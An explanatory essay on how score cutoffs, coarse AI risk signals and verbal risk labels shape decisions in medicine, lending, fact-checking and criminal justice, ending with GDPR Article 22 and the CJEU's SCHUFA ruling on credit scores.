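Doctors classify babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth as having very low birth weight. Lighter babies are generally more likely to die, but *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) found that US babies just below this cutoff were about 1 percentage point less likely to die within a year than babies just above it, whose death rate was 5.5%. Their hospital care also cost about $4,000 more, from a base of about $40,000. They probably survived more often because the classification brought them extra treatment.

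Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011), in *Saving Babies?*, questioned the data. Hospitals often round birth weights, so an unusual number of babies have a recorded weight of exactly 1,500 grams, and those babies had a high death rate. They count as above the cutoff, which makes that side look worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the babies just above the cutoff are recorded at exactly 1,500 grams and 9% of them die, while the rate for all other babies on both sides is 5%. The average above the cutoff is then

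0.20 × 9 + 0.80 × 5 = 5.8%,

which creates a gap of 0.8 percentage points even if the classification has no effect.

When Barreca and colleagues left out babies very close to the cutoff, the estimated benefit shrank considerably. Almond and colleagues replied that the benefit was smaller but still large, and that leaving those babies out made little difference to the estimate for hospitals with less advanced newborn care. The classification probably does affect treatment, but the estimated benefit of 1 percentage point may well be too high.

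Rounding is less of a problem when the cutoff is a birthday. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared US heart attack patients admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of the younger group and 5.3% of the older group, a relative fall of about a quarter, although the patients differed in age by a few weeks at most.

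Economists call this left-digit bias. Campbell (2023), who tests for it in criminal sentencing, defines it as paying more attention to a number's leftmost digit than to the others. Doctors may think of a 79-year-old patient as "in his seventies" and an 80-year-old as "in his eighties", which turns an exact number into a band that nobody designed. But the drop doesn't have to come from surgeons, because patients and their families may have thought the same way and refused the operation.

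### Separating the label from the advice

To interpret a jump, it helps to list everything that changes at the cutoff.

| Cutoff | What changes besides a small difference in risk |
|---|---|
| Age 79 to 80 | The first digit of the patient's age |
| Mid-Atlantic city, new-arrest score of 4 to 5 | The score, but not the advice, if the score for missing court is 3 or more |
| Mid-Atlantic city, new-arrest score of 5 to 6 | The score and the advice |
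| FICO score of 619 to 620 | The software's advice and how much checking the lender must do |
| Birth weight of 1,500 grams | The classification, and possibly the hospital's rules for treatment |

If only the band changes at a cutoff, a jump in decisions there can't be caused by deference to a recommendation. If the recommended action changes too, the jump combines the effects of the band and the recommendation. The city's rules would allow a rough comparison. Suppose the release rate drops by 4 percentage points (an invented number) where a 4 becomes a 5 and the advice stays the same, and by 14 where a 5 becomes a 6 and the advice changes to detention. The recommendation would then account for about 10 of the 14 percentage points. Researchers would need to use the points underlying the scores to compare people close to each cutoff, because the average person with a 5 is riskier than the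 average person with a 4.

This subtraction assumes that, apart from the advice, a 6 alarms judges no more than a 5 does. That may be wrong, since 6 is the highest score. A safer method is to compare decisions at one cutoff before and after someone attaches advice to it, as Albright did in Kentucky. Even that method fails if the advice comes with a duty to act, as when a hospital requires nurses to call a doctor once a patient's warning score reaches a cutoff.

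How to interpret a jump also depends on whether the decision-maker can see the exact number. A jump may be a sensible response to limited information when a judge sees only "4" or "5", or hears only a risk level, as the Kentucky judges did. But a surgeon who knows that a patient turned 80 last week learns nothing more from the word "eighties". The city's judges were between these cases. They saw only the grouped scores but had the training and the facts to work out the points themselves. If they rarely did so in the time they had, part of the 14-point drop may come from grouping the points, and showing them the points could shrink the drop without any change to the advice.

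## Can a coarse signal lead to better decisions than the full number?

Someone who reasons perfectly can't make better decisions with less information. If a bank's software shows "above 50%" instead of a 78% chance of repayment, a loan officer who reasons perfectly won't decide any better, because she could already tell from the 78% that the chance was above 50%.

Real loan officers may give a score too much or too little weight. In that case, grouping scores can improve their decisions, as Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) show in *Calibrated Coarsening*.

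### How grouping scores can correct a mistake

Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant who is more likely than not to repay, and the model's score is the best available estimate of that chance. The officer doesn't fully trust the score, so she averages it with her own impression. Of the applicants who score above 50%, half score 55% and half score 90%, so "above 50%" means an average score of 72.5%.

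| Officer's own impression | Her estimate if she sees 55% | Her estimate if she sees 90% | Her estimate if she sees "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47.5%, so she refuses | 65%, so she approves | 56%, so she approves |
| 15% | 35%, so she refuses | 52.5%, so she approves | 44%, so she refuses |

If her impression is 40%, grouping corrects a mistake. She would wrongly refuse an applicant if she saw his exact score of 55%, but she approves him when she can't tell him apart from an applicant with 90%. Grouping can also help below the cutoff. If her impression is 60%, she would wrongly approve someone if she saw his exact score of 45%, but she refuses him when she sees only "below 50%", which could equally mean 10%.

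If her impression is 15%, grouping causes a mistake that is more serious than the one it prevents when her impression is 40%. Approving the applicant at 55% raises her chance of being right from 45% to 55%, but refusing the applicant at 90% lowers it from 90% to 10%. Grouping therefore helps in this example only if impressions of 40% are more than eight times as common as impressions of 15%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if an officer misweighs the exact score, a designer who knew the officer's impression of each applicant could always find a two-band signal that leads to better decisions. Designers rarely know these impressions, so they need one cutoff for everyone. The best single cutoff is usually close to the decision threshold for someone who has only the model's score. A different cutoff could persuade more people to follow the signal, but Dreyfuss and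 Hoong expect this effect to be small, since few people would ignore a cutoff of 50% but follow one of 52%.

### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 US loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists made hypothetical decisions about simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refusing one that the borrower had not. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five formats, in random order.

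| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The model's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cutoff beat the full probability by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 7) and the application alone by 6. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces the advantage over the full probability to about 3 points. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% cutoff than with the full probability, or around three seconds per application.

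The other two cutoffs led to decisions about as good as those made without AI. An officer who learns that an applicant's chance of repaying is above 30% still doesn't know whether it is above 50%. With the 70% cutoff, an applicant with a 65% chance gets a "No", although the officer should approve the loan. Specialists adjusted somewhat for the cutoff, approving more of the "No" cases when it was higher, but not enough to make up for the lost information.

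The specialists gave their own judgment too much weight relative to the model's. The 50% cutoff helped mainly by getting them to approve good applicants they would otherwise have refused, especially when their own estimate was between about a third and two-thirds. When they felt strongly about an applicant, they often overrode the signal.

Some people benefited much more than others. Compared with having no AI, the 50% cutoff raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups did about equally well unaided. Less experienced specialists started 8 points behind more experienced ones and made up about half the gap. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the best cutoff for each person would add another 2.5 points. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) is the registration for a trial of personal cutoffs with 200–300 participants,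 but it lists no results.

At the end of the study, 69 of the 149 specialists said they would prefer the full probability, 45 a two-band signal, and 35 no AI. When asked for their ideal cutoff, many chose one above 50%, which would probably have made their decisions less accurate. They may have chosen it because lenders often train staff to pick out clearly good applicants.

### Less information or better advice?

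The specialists in this experiment earned the same bonus for avoiding either kind of error, so they should have approved everyone above 50% and refused everyone else. "Above 50%" was therefore in effect a recommendation to approve. This makes the experiment better evidence for giving people a recommendation instead of a probability than for giving them less information. The results for the 30% and 70% cutoffs support this interpretation, because those signals were just as coarse and didn't help. A recommendation also seemed to work better than a probability in the Utrecht hospital.

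A two-band signal also fixes the threshold in advance. If a default costs a bank ten times what it earns from a good loan, the bank should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above about 91%. A loan officer who sees 78% can tell that the applicant falls below that threshold, but couldn't tell this from "above 50%". A bank using a two-band signal therefore has to change the cutoff whenever its costs change.

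Dreyfuss and Hoong mostly assume that the designer and the officer want the same thing. When their goals differ, the designer can use coarsening to steer the officer. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Lindsay (2020), in *Increasing Employment with Coarse Information*, show in theory how an agency could increase employment by giving employers less precise information about workers' skills. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of doing the job well. If the agency combines workers who have a 40% chance with an equal number who have a 70% chance, the group's average is 55% and the employer hires them all, which helps the weaker workers but not the employer. A lender whose managers want more loans could steer its own officers in the same way.

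### When the officer knows something the model doesn't

The model had all eight facts that the specialists saw about each applicant, and adding a specialist's opinion to the model's score didn't improve predictions of repayment. Following the model every time would have been right in 82% of cases, 8 percentage points more than people achieved with the best format. The two-band signal is therefore the best option in this setting only if a human has to make the decision.

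Loan officers often know more than this. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied officers' written comments on small-business borrowers. Liu, who discussed the paper, says the comments cover business prospects, family support and referrals, among other subjects.

A two-band signal makes this kind of knowledge harder to use. Suppose a perfect reasoner learns something about an applicant's business that halves the odds of repayment.

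| What she sees | Chance of repayment before the news | Chance after the news | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 38% | Refuse |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | Approve |
| "Above 50%" | 72.5% | 57% | Approve |

The news should change her decision about the applicant at 55% but not the one at 90%. With the two-band signal she approves both, which is a mistake for the applicant at 55%. How often this matters depends on how many applicants are close to the cutoff and how much officers really know.

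In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations than when they accepted them automatically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). This suggests that some officers know enough to improve on the AI's recommendations.

More detail can lead people to use less of what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people chose job candidates with an AI's help. They could see a rating for personality fit that the AI couldn't, and this rating mattered more to the correct answer than education or experience. People relied less on the rating when they saw the AI's reasoning.

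*Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, by Graeber, Roth and Sammon, uses stock-market reactions to company earnings to argue that people rely more on categories when a decision is hard. If so, a busy officer who is shown both the band and the number as a compromise may pay attention mostly to the band.

### Three bands for fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested coarse signals on people who could look up information the AI lacked. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

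The 1,501 people who saw the exact probability were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the model alone (73.3%). They did better than the model when it put the probability at 50%, judging 62% of those statements correctly, but when it was confident, they would have done better by following it. They spent about 40% less time on statements the model rated as certain to be true than on those it rated at 50%.

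Agarwal and colleagues attribute this under-response mostly to participants' overconfidence, not distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite, so the cause may differ between amateurs and professionals.

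A second experiment, with about 2,000 people, compared several formats. One format, Stoplight, grouped the probabilities into three bands with cutoffs at 40% and 68%. Despite its name, it used no colours or labels and showed only the average probability in each band (24%, 57% or 81%). This makes it a cleaner test of coarsening than a signal that people could read as "yes" or "no".

People were right 72.5% of the time with three bands, 72.3% with the exact probability, and 68.9% when they knew only the overall share of true statements. Using bands instead of the exact probability made no measurable difference to accuracy. It also didn't restore people's effort, since they spent about 45 seconds on each statement with either format, compared with 48 when they had no AI assessment.

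The results of the first experiment help to explain why three bands were enough. People were right about 73% of the time when they saw a probability of 24%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%. If a designer combined equal numbers of these two kinds of case, the screen would show 52.5% for every case. Average accuracy would then fall from 76% to about 63%, because people could no longer tell which outcome was more likely. But within each of the three bands, accuracy rose or fell in nearly a straight line as the probability changed, so showing the band's average probability reduced accuracy very little.

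This calculation assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability on the screen. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this fails when the human and the model rely on the same facts. Suppose the screen shows 50% for a mixture of statements, but the model is certain about each one. If people also find these statements easy, they will do much better than on statements the model actually rates at 50%. A small effect of this kind appeared in the fact-checking experiment, where people without an AI assessment did almost 2 points better than predicted.

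Accuracy depended more on who made the decision than on whether people saw three bands or the exact number. The most accurate arrangement used the model's prediction alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and left the other statements to people. It was right 74.9% of the time when people saw the model's probability for the statements they judged, and 74.7% when they didn't.

The case for letting the model decide gets stronger as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of the same kind of statements, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would be right on only 83.0%.

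### Adjusting the number to suit the user

Another option is to keep the number but adjust it to suit the person reading it. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and said how confident they were. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

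The AI's probabilities were accurate on average in each of the three main groups, but the researchers varied how well those probabilities fitted with the players' own confidence. If both the player and the AI become more confident in red, red should also become more likely. In the group with the worst fit, red could be 20 percentage points less likely in a situation where both were more confident in it, because the researchers had biased the sample of cards that players saw. In the group with the best fit, the largest such drop was 6 points.

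Players whose first guess was wrong ended up with the right one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. An accurate probability can therefore be hard to use, even for people who respond to it sensibly.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem by adjusting the AI's probabilities to account for the players' confidence. The largest failure fell from 20 points to 12, but players made the right final guess only about 2 points more often. The method also needs data on how confident users are, which a court or bank would have to collect.

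### Ten bands in college admissions

The loan and fact-checking experiments paid people for accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied college admissions officers, whose decisions have no correct answer, and found little sign that a coarse score changed those decisions.

The researchers worked with a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. They built two models of similar accuracy to predict admission, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 showing which tenth of the applicant pool an applicant fell into. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and officers saw one of the two scores at random.

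Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, mostly because the officers were looking at many of the same strengths and weaknesses that the scores reflected, rather than because they deferred to the scores. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), even though the two scores were about two places apart on average.

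The result doesn't rule out an effect of 1 percentage point, which would be a relative increase of about a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants got in. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers gave the scores little weight or just ignored small differences between them.

The university didn't use a score cutoff to admit or reject applicants, and it presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Ten bands with no action attached are very different from a two-band signal split at the decision threshold. The experiment didn't compare formats, so it can't show that this difference explains the weak response, but it does show that people don't necessarily defer to a coarse score.

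Showing the full number has an advantage when equally good models disagree. Suppose one model gives a loan applicant a 49% chance of repaying and another gives him 51%. A loan officer would probably treat him the same way whichever number she saw. But if she sees only whether he is above or below a 50% cutoff, the two models give her opposite signals. The more she defers to the signal, the more his loan depends on which model the bank bought.

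## What do people take "low", "moderate" and "high" risk to mean?

A judge who sees "high risk" usually has to guess where the cutoff is, whereas the loan specialists who saw "above 50%" knew exactly. People make very different guesses, partly because the designers of risk tools use the same words in different ways.

### Three ways to define a risk band

A designer can define a risk category by absolute probability, rank or points. "High" could mean at least a 50% chance of a new arrest within two years, or a higher risk than most people in some reference group. In Kentucky, it meant a score of 14 or more points. A reader can't work out the probability or the rank from a points cutoff unless somebody looks up what happened to people with that many points.

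COMPAS, the tool that judges used in Broward County, ranks each person against a reference group and gives a score from 1 to 10, based on which tenth of the group they would fall into. Scores of 1–4 are low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. About 30% of the reference group is therefore high risk by definition, however few of them go on to commit crimes.

Suppose the reference group has 1,000 people, and the tool predicts arrest for a violent crime within two years. The arrest figures here are invented.

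| Score | Label | People | Arrested | Not arrested | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Low | 400 | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| 5–7 | Medium | 300 | 45 | 255 | 15% |
| 8–10 | High | 300 | 96 | 204 | 32% |

People in the "high" band are arrested at twice the average rate of 16% and more than six times the rate in the low band, so the label is accurate as a statement about rank. But 68% of them are not arrested, so a judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably be arrested" would be wrong about most of them. If crime fell and every rate in the table halved, the labels would stay the same, although only 16% of the high band would be arrested.

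The Static-99R is a ten-item checklist that estimates the risk that a man with a record of sexual offending will commit another sexual offence. For years, a score of 6 counted as "High". Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* gives two five-year reoffending rates for that score: 31.2% in a sample of men at unusually high risk, and 14.7% in the samples that the tool's workbook recommends for most evaluations. By the second figure, about 85% of men who scored 6 were not caught committing another sexual offence in that time.

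### What court staff think the words mean

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) asked 309 people who work in US juvenile courts, about four-fifths of them probation officers, to estimate the chance of reoffending at different risk levels. Each participant read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied his risk level and asked how likely he was to commit another crime in the next year. Later, participants estimated the chance of a new crime at each of the four risk levels for a young person about whom they knew nothing else.

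| Risk level | Average estimate for Michael | Lowest and highest estimates for Michael | Average estimate for an unspecified young person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0% and 50% | 18% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5% and 80% | 37% |
| High | 51% | 0% and 81% | 61% |
| Very high | About 54% | 30% and 91% | 73% |

The average estimates rise from "low" to "high", but participants disagreed a lot. At least one participant who read that Michael was "low" risk gave him about the same chance of reoffending as the average participant who read that he was "high" risk.

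"Very high" added almost nothing to "high" for Michael, but it added 12 percentage points when participants rated all four levels. Participants may have spread out their answers once they could compare the labels, or a first arrest for simple assault may have made "very high" hard to believe in Michael's case. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, found a similar effect of comparison among 60 forensic clinicians, who assess offenders for courts and secure hospitals. The clinicians disagreed about what risk words meant, and the words they chose for one group of violent offenders depended on which other group they compared it with.

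Nobody could have known the right answers for Michael, because there are no established reoffending rates for young people at each risk level. Yet 33 people in the same survey said the reports in their courts gave a percentage chance of reoffending, including 18 who worked in states whose tools have no such data. Perhaps those 18 remembered their own guesses as part of the report.

Participants then learned that Michael had broken the terms of his probation by testing positive for marijuana. On average, they put the chance that they would revoke his probation and place him in a facility, or recommend doing so, at only 10.5%. The risk label had no clear direct effect on this answer. But each 10-point increase in a participant's estimate of reoffending was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in their stated chance of placement. At that rate, two officers who read "moderate"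 as 20% and 60% would differ by about 8 points in their chance of placing the same boy. Some of this association may reflect strictness, since a strict officer might give higher answers to both questions.

McPhee and colleagues also excluded 221 people who got basic facts about Michael wrong, 123 of whom failed or skipped the question about his risk level. The participants were unpaid volunteers filling in an online survey, so working judges are probably more attentive.

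### Words, percentages and frequencies

Two numbers that mean the same thing can also produce different reactions. *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) found that people thought a psychiatric patient was much more dangerous when the risk of violence was given as "2 out of 10" than when it was given as "20%". In a follow-up, *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues argue that "2 out of 10" makes readers picture two people attacking somebody, while a percentage doesn't make them picture anyone.

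The size of the numbers can mislead people too. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* reports that most people think a risk of 1,286 out of 10,000 is worse than one of 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high.

Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) used the Static-99R to compare words with numbers. They gave 211 people called for jury duty a short tutorial on the tool and a description of a sexual offender. His score was either 1 or 6, and each participant saw it in one of three formats.

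| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Low | High |
| Relative risk | Three-quarters of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical rate |
| Reoffending rate over five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

Participants rated how likely the man was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and whether he needed the strictest supervision. Those who saw a category rated the high scorer as clearly riskier than the low scorer. Those who saw percentages gave the two men almost identical ratings, even though one percentage was more than three times the other.

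The category did not necessarily give people a more accurate idea of the risk. Across all the formats, 95% of participants said the man would commit another sexual offence within five years. Among those who had read that his rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's, almost 80% said he was more likely to reoffend than other offenders. Participants seem to have started with a firm belief that sex offenders reoffend, which the numbers didn't change. They already greatly overestimated the risk, and the word "high" raised their estimates further.

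In *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018) found that labels could also change verdicts. Their mock jurors decided whether to commit a man as a sexually violent predator, which means detaining him after he has served his sentence. An expert described his Static-99R result at one of four risk levels, in words or in numbers. A higher risk level made jurors more likely to commit him only when the expert used words. Jurors also overestimated the risk, especially when the expert described a higher risk in words.

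Some states set a threshold for this decision by law. Washington, for example, requires that reoffending be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The estimated probability for a score of 6 on the Static-99R is far below that over five years, although the risk over a lifetime is higher and some offences never reach the police. A juror who hears "31%" can at least see that the estimate is below the threshold, whereas one who hears "high risk" could easily assume that the man meets it.

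The advantage of words over numbers may not be reliable, though. In *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, Lehmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) ran an adapted version of Varela's experiment with 166 people and newer reoffending rates. Participants responded to the risk level, but the format made no clear difference. The researchers could explain 9% of the variation in ratings before accounting for participants' personality and attitudes, including attitudes to sex offenders, and 34% afterward. The sample was small for detecting whether the effect of format depends on the risk level, so the study weakens Varela's result but doesn't overturn it.

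Labels may also matter less when they accompany a number. In Hilton and colleagues' experiment, adding a risk word to a numerical probability did not change the clinicians' hypothetical decisions.

### An experiment in which the format made no difference

*Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment for bail. In it, 246 people who work in pretrial courts received a description of someone facing charges. The researchers varied whether the risk was low or high, whether the person was Black or White, whether the result was a probability or a frequency, and whether it described success or failure (for example, an 80% chance of no problems or a 20% chance of problems). Neither the format nor the success or failure framing changed the participants' release recommendations overall.

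This result is compatible with the finding that jurors respond more to "high" than to a percentage, because both formats here were numerical. But it conflicts with Slovic and colleagues' finding that frequencies alarm people more than probabilities. The conflict can't be explained by Slovic having studied amateurs, because clinicians also kept more patients in hospital after reading a frequency.

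One possible reason is that the risks were different. The prospect of a psychiatric patient attacking someone is frightening, whereas much of what courts worry about before trial is missed hearings. If frequencies work by calling up frightening images, they should have less effect when the event isn't frightening.

Another possible explanation is that the charge largely settles the recommendation. In *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023) found that the release matrices of 29 Indiana counties gave more weight to the charge than to the risk level. They estimate that, if judges follow these matrices at the usual rate, the risk assessment explains only 20–36% of the variation in decisions. Court staff who also give more weight to the charge have little reason to react to how the risk is worded.

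The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. About 123 people saw each format, so if half of them would make a given recommendation, the margin of error on the difference between formats is about 12 percentage points. Still, a later experiment had a similar result. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025) gave 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers either a single probability (30%, 40% or 50%) or a range of 30–50%. Which of these they saw made no difference to their decisions. Participants either interpreted the figure in their own way or made up their own criteria for risk.

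In Zottola and colleagues' experiment, the defendant's race affected only how participants responded to the risk level. Participants were more likely to attach conditions to a White defendant's release if the risk was high than if it was low, but the risk level made no such difference for Black defendants. Recommendations did not differ by race overall, and the next table uses invented numbers to show how both results can be true.

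| Defendant | Low risk: released with conditions | High risk: released with conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Black | 55% | 55% | 55% |

In this example, low-risk Black defendants get conditions more often than low-risk White defendants, and high-risk Black defendants get them less often than high-risk White defendants. A court that checked only the averages would see no disparity. The finding is based on about 60 participants for each combination of race and risk level, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, courts may not be able to make decisions fairer by rewording the output, because better wording won't help a low-risk defendant if the judge doesn't respond to the risk level.

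### The case against categories

Judges and practitioners prefer categories to numbers, and two of the most widely used forensic tools, including an earlier version of the Static-99R, require categories. In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich (2018) argues that experts should stop using them. His empirical reasons are that people disagree about what level of risk counts as "high" and that sorting a continuous estimate into categories doesn't improve its predictions. He also argues that calling a risk "high", like setting any cutoff, involves a value judgment about errors, and that in a jury trial the jury should make that judgment.

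McPhee's survey strongly supports the point about disagreement. The point about prediction is correct but matters little, because categories are meant to help people use a prediction, and Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment shows that a coarse signal can sometimes do that. The objection about values is the most serious, because a jury that hears only the word doesn't know the expert's threshold and so can't disagree with it.

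Defenders of categories can reply that numbers have problems too. Varela's participants largely ignored them, and the numbers depend on the sample used. For a Static-99R score of 1, the five-year rate is 9.4% in one sample and 3.8% in another, so an expert can more than double the figure by choosing the first. Scurich answers that the flaws of other formats don't justify using categories. That is fair, but a court that bans categories would still need a way to get jurors to take in the numbers.

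His objection is also weaker against labels that only describe rank. "Above average" is a factual claim that somebody can check against a reference group, and the jury still has to decide whether the risk is high enough to detain someone.

### A common language with five levels

Another response is to keep the categories and define them. *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System* (Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues, 2017) proposed one set of levels for all the risk tools that prisons and probation services use. The definitions combine a reoffending rate with a description of the person's problems, as summarised in *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021).

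| Level | Expected to reoffend within two years | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | Little riskier than the general population |
| II | 5–30% | One or two problems linked to crime |
| III | 30–49% | Several such problems; the average case |
| IV | 50–84% | Many severe problems |
| V | Over 85% | Most of the major problems, severe and long-standing |

This answers much of Scurich's point about disagreement, since a reader can look up what Level III means. But the system defines Level III both as a probability and as the average case. The two definitions agree only if the average person has a 30–49% chance of reoffending, which isn't true for every kind of crime.

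Sexual reoffending is much rarer. When the developers of the Static-99R adopted the system, they centred Level III on the median score and made it wide enough to hold about half of their sample. They found no group that was virtually certain to reoffend, so they dropped Level V and split Level IV in two. Level III, now labelled "Average", covers scores of 1 to 3. By the figures above, a man with a score of 1 has about a 4% chance of a new sexual offence within five years. "Level III" can therefore mean a 4% chance of a sexual offence over five years or a 40% chance of a different event over two. Under the new labels, the man described to Varela's participants as "Low" would be "Average" with the same score.

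Hogan and Olver describe a study of an outpatient programme for sexual violence, where 45% of participants moved from the lowest of five categories to Level III when the new system replaced the old one, even though their scores hadn't changed. Probation officers had referred many of them to find out whether they needed compulsory treatment or closer supervision, so the new label could have led to a different recommendation.

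Hogan and Olver also tested whether two tools that had adopted the levels would put the same person in the same one. In a sample of 1,404 men who had committed sexual offences, the Static-99R and a tool that also considers treatment needs agreed in just over a third of cases. To see how low that is, suppose that two completely unrelated tools each put 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% of people in the five levels. They would agree by chance in

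0.05² + 0.20² + 0.50² + 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.335,

or about a third of cases. The men in the study were prisoners in treatment programmes and probably weren't spread across the levels in that way, so the real chance rate was different. Many of the disagreements may also have been by a single level. But a shared vocabulary clearly didn't make the two tools interchangeable, and a defendant's level could depend on which one the evaluator picked.

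### Choosing better labels

A risk label should come with the event it refers to, the period and the rate. "High risk" could become "of 100 men with this score, about 15 were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years and 85 were not". Mentioning the 85 who were not rearrested may offset some of the alarm that frequencies cause, though Zottola and colleagues found no benefit from describing success instead of failure. The risk report should also name the reference group, because the rate for the same score can double from one group to another. Public Safety Canada recommends giving a category along with a probability, a percentile and a comparison with the typical offender. Lehmann and colleagues also favour using several formats, because nobody knows in advance which biases a reader will have.

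Readers often distinguish fewer risk levels than designers expect. Krauss and colleagues' jurors treated four risk levels as two, low and high. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* reports a similar problem with a US military safety standard that has five words for probability. On a 100-point scale, people rated "frequent" at 72 and "probable" at 68, and "remote" at 20 and "improbable" at 18, so they distinguished only about three levels. If readers are going to merge the bands anyway, the designer should merge them first and choose the dividing line, because otherwise each reader will put it somewhere different.

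Some names also suggest what to do. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* points out that "negligible" can sound like a decision that a risk needs no action, when the assessor meant only that it was very small. Varela and colleagues make the same point about forensic reports, where a clinician who uses categories may be "implicitly recommending a course of action". A court that wants an estimate can ask for a neutral name such as "Level III" or "above average", with the rate beside it. If everyone in a band is supposed to get a detention hearing, calling the band "detention hearing recommended" would be more honest, because a defence lawyer could then see the recommendation and argue against it.

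## When does the law treat a score as the decision?

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument that a company selling credit scores only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions. It did so even though the score in the case gave a probability of repayment and did not advise whether to lend. The court was interpreting Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that computers make about people.

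### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold:

- There is a decision about a person. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate somebody, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or finances.
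- The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a national or EU law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. This applies even if nobody complains. Someone subject to a permitted automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the exception is a contract or consent, they can also contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

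A company can't safely avoid the second condition just by having an employee press the final button. EU data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. According to Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, companies had generally assumed that a human last step kept them outside Article 22, even if the employee relied heavily on a score.

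### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in broad terms. It wouldn't say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, which was true in the sense that somebody still had to choose a cutoff.

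The regional data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that it was, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

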